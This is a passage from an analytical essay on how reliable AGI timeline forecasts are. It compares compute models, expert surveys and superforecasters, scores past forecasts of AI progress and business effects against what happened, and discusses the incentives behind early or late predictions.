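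Similar older models have had the same trouble. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Later analyses with updated trends gave dates near 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated the influential models or tried to find where they fail.

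### Asking experts and trained forecasters

Surveys avoid having to choose a model, but small changes in the question can greatly affect the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be fully automated by 2116. Some gap makes sense, since employers have to adopt the machines, but 69 years is hard to justify if the machines are better at everything. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

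Experts have long had a poor record of forecasting AI. An analysis of 95 past predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts did no better than other people. Many said human-level AI was about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction.

Forecasting platforms and superforecasters have a better record, but mostly on other kinds of question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, covering periods from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts were systematically biased in some areas with large consequences. AGI is a single event that has never happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. A forecasting question about AGI also needs a definition that can be checked, and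 a narrower definition usually leads to an earlier forecast date.

Forecasters have also tended to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters' published dates for AGI, using one rough definition. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several then moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If forecasters can predict which way they will revise their dates over the next few months, they should already have made that revision.

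### Whose forecasts were closest

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many forecasts of the steps towards it have reached their target dates. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
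| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached by a model from April 2026, which METR measured in May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
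| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and the AGI he forecasts would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.

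The AI 2027 scenario was also too fast, though not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At that pace, an event the scenario predicted for April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in December 2027. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

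These results don't mean that every AGI forecast should move earlier. Most of the large misses were in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers and where models have improved fastest. The misses also had a common cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. A forecast that already includes the same correction should not move earlier again because of these misses.

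Even so, the misses are a reason to give the panel's late dates less weight. In the same survey, its experts put AGI around 2050 and expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

### Forecasts about work and business

Nobody seems to have scored forecasts of business productivity as thoroughly. The nearest equivalent is AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which covers 11 prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. The only correct one was for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four wrong ones included predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code that year, and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

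That fits the idea that people expect too little of AI in tests and too much of it at work, but five predictions are weak evidence. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, and AI now does write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

McKinsey's surveys are better evidence because the respondents were ordinary managers. The share who expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year was more than twice the share who later said it had. However, these managers were forecasting staff numbers rather than productivity.

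Other forecasters did well on the economy. Todd and most of the forecasters he compared correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. So some forecasts about business were too low, though AI affected staffing less than managers expected.

Sceptical forecasts of AI capability have repeatedly been too low, which supports people who expect AGI soon. But the managers closest to the work were too optimistic, which supports those who expect a long period of modest business gains. Which error is relevant to an AGI forecast depends on how the forecast defines AGI. Legg's minimal AGI is defined by capability, so the first error is more relevant. Both matter for OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at real work.

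It will take time to score business forecasts better. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came out only in March. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate can't be tested fully until the 2030s, and even then other changes in the economy could hide an effect as small as the one he predicts.

### Who benefits from an early or late date

Laboratory leaders have a reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because such forecasts help them raise money and recruit researchers. Anthropic sold shares to the public less than two years after Amodei's Davos forecast. The AI Futures Project wants the industry to pause or slow down, and an early date makes doing so look more urgent.

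Consultancies benefit if AI changes business slowly, because companies then have time to buy advice. BCG tells chief executives to plan for AI that keeps improving but stays uneven, and says that change management, skills, incentives and culture will then distinguish successful companies. Consultancies sell help with all of these. In a version of Pascal's wager, BCG argues that no preparation will save a company if AI reaches virtuoso level at everything, so companies should prepare for the future in which preparation helps. This is an argument about what to plan for, and it would work equally well if AGI were 90% likely. It also leaves out intermediate cases for which a company could prepare, such as AI that matches a typical office worker but not a virtuoso.

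A forecaster's incentive to predict AGI is a reason to give the forecast less weight, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, then hears a laboratory leader predict that it will. If the leader was 90% likely to say so whether or not AGI was coming by then, the chance stays at 40%. If the leader was 90% likely to say so if AGI was coming but only 60% likely if it was not, the chance rises to 50%. It should fall only if leaders are more likely to make such predictions when AGI is not coming by then.

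Todd's results also suggest that incentives are a poor guide to accuracy. Superforecasters generally had much less to gain from their answers than laboratory leaders did, yet their forecasts were further off. One likely reason is that people who already believed AGI was near chose to found or join laboratories, so the belief came before the financial interest. People in laboratories also see unreleased models.

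A forecast is more informative when it goes against the forecaster's interest. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, which weakened its case for urgency, so its recent move to earlier dates is more credible. A laboratory leader who pushed a date back just before raising money would deserve similar attention.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip makers turned it into a target because anyone who missed it would fall behind. Predictions of AGI by 2028 may likewise attract the money and people needed to build it. Predictions could also delay AGI. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to respond to their forecast by slowing down. If that happened, the forecast could turn out too early even if it was a good estimate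 when they made it.
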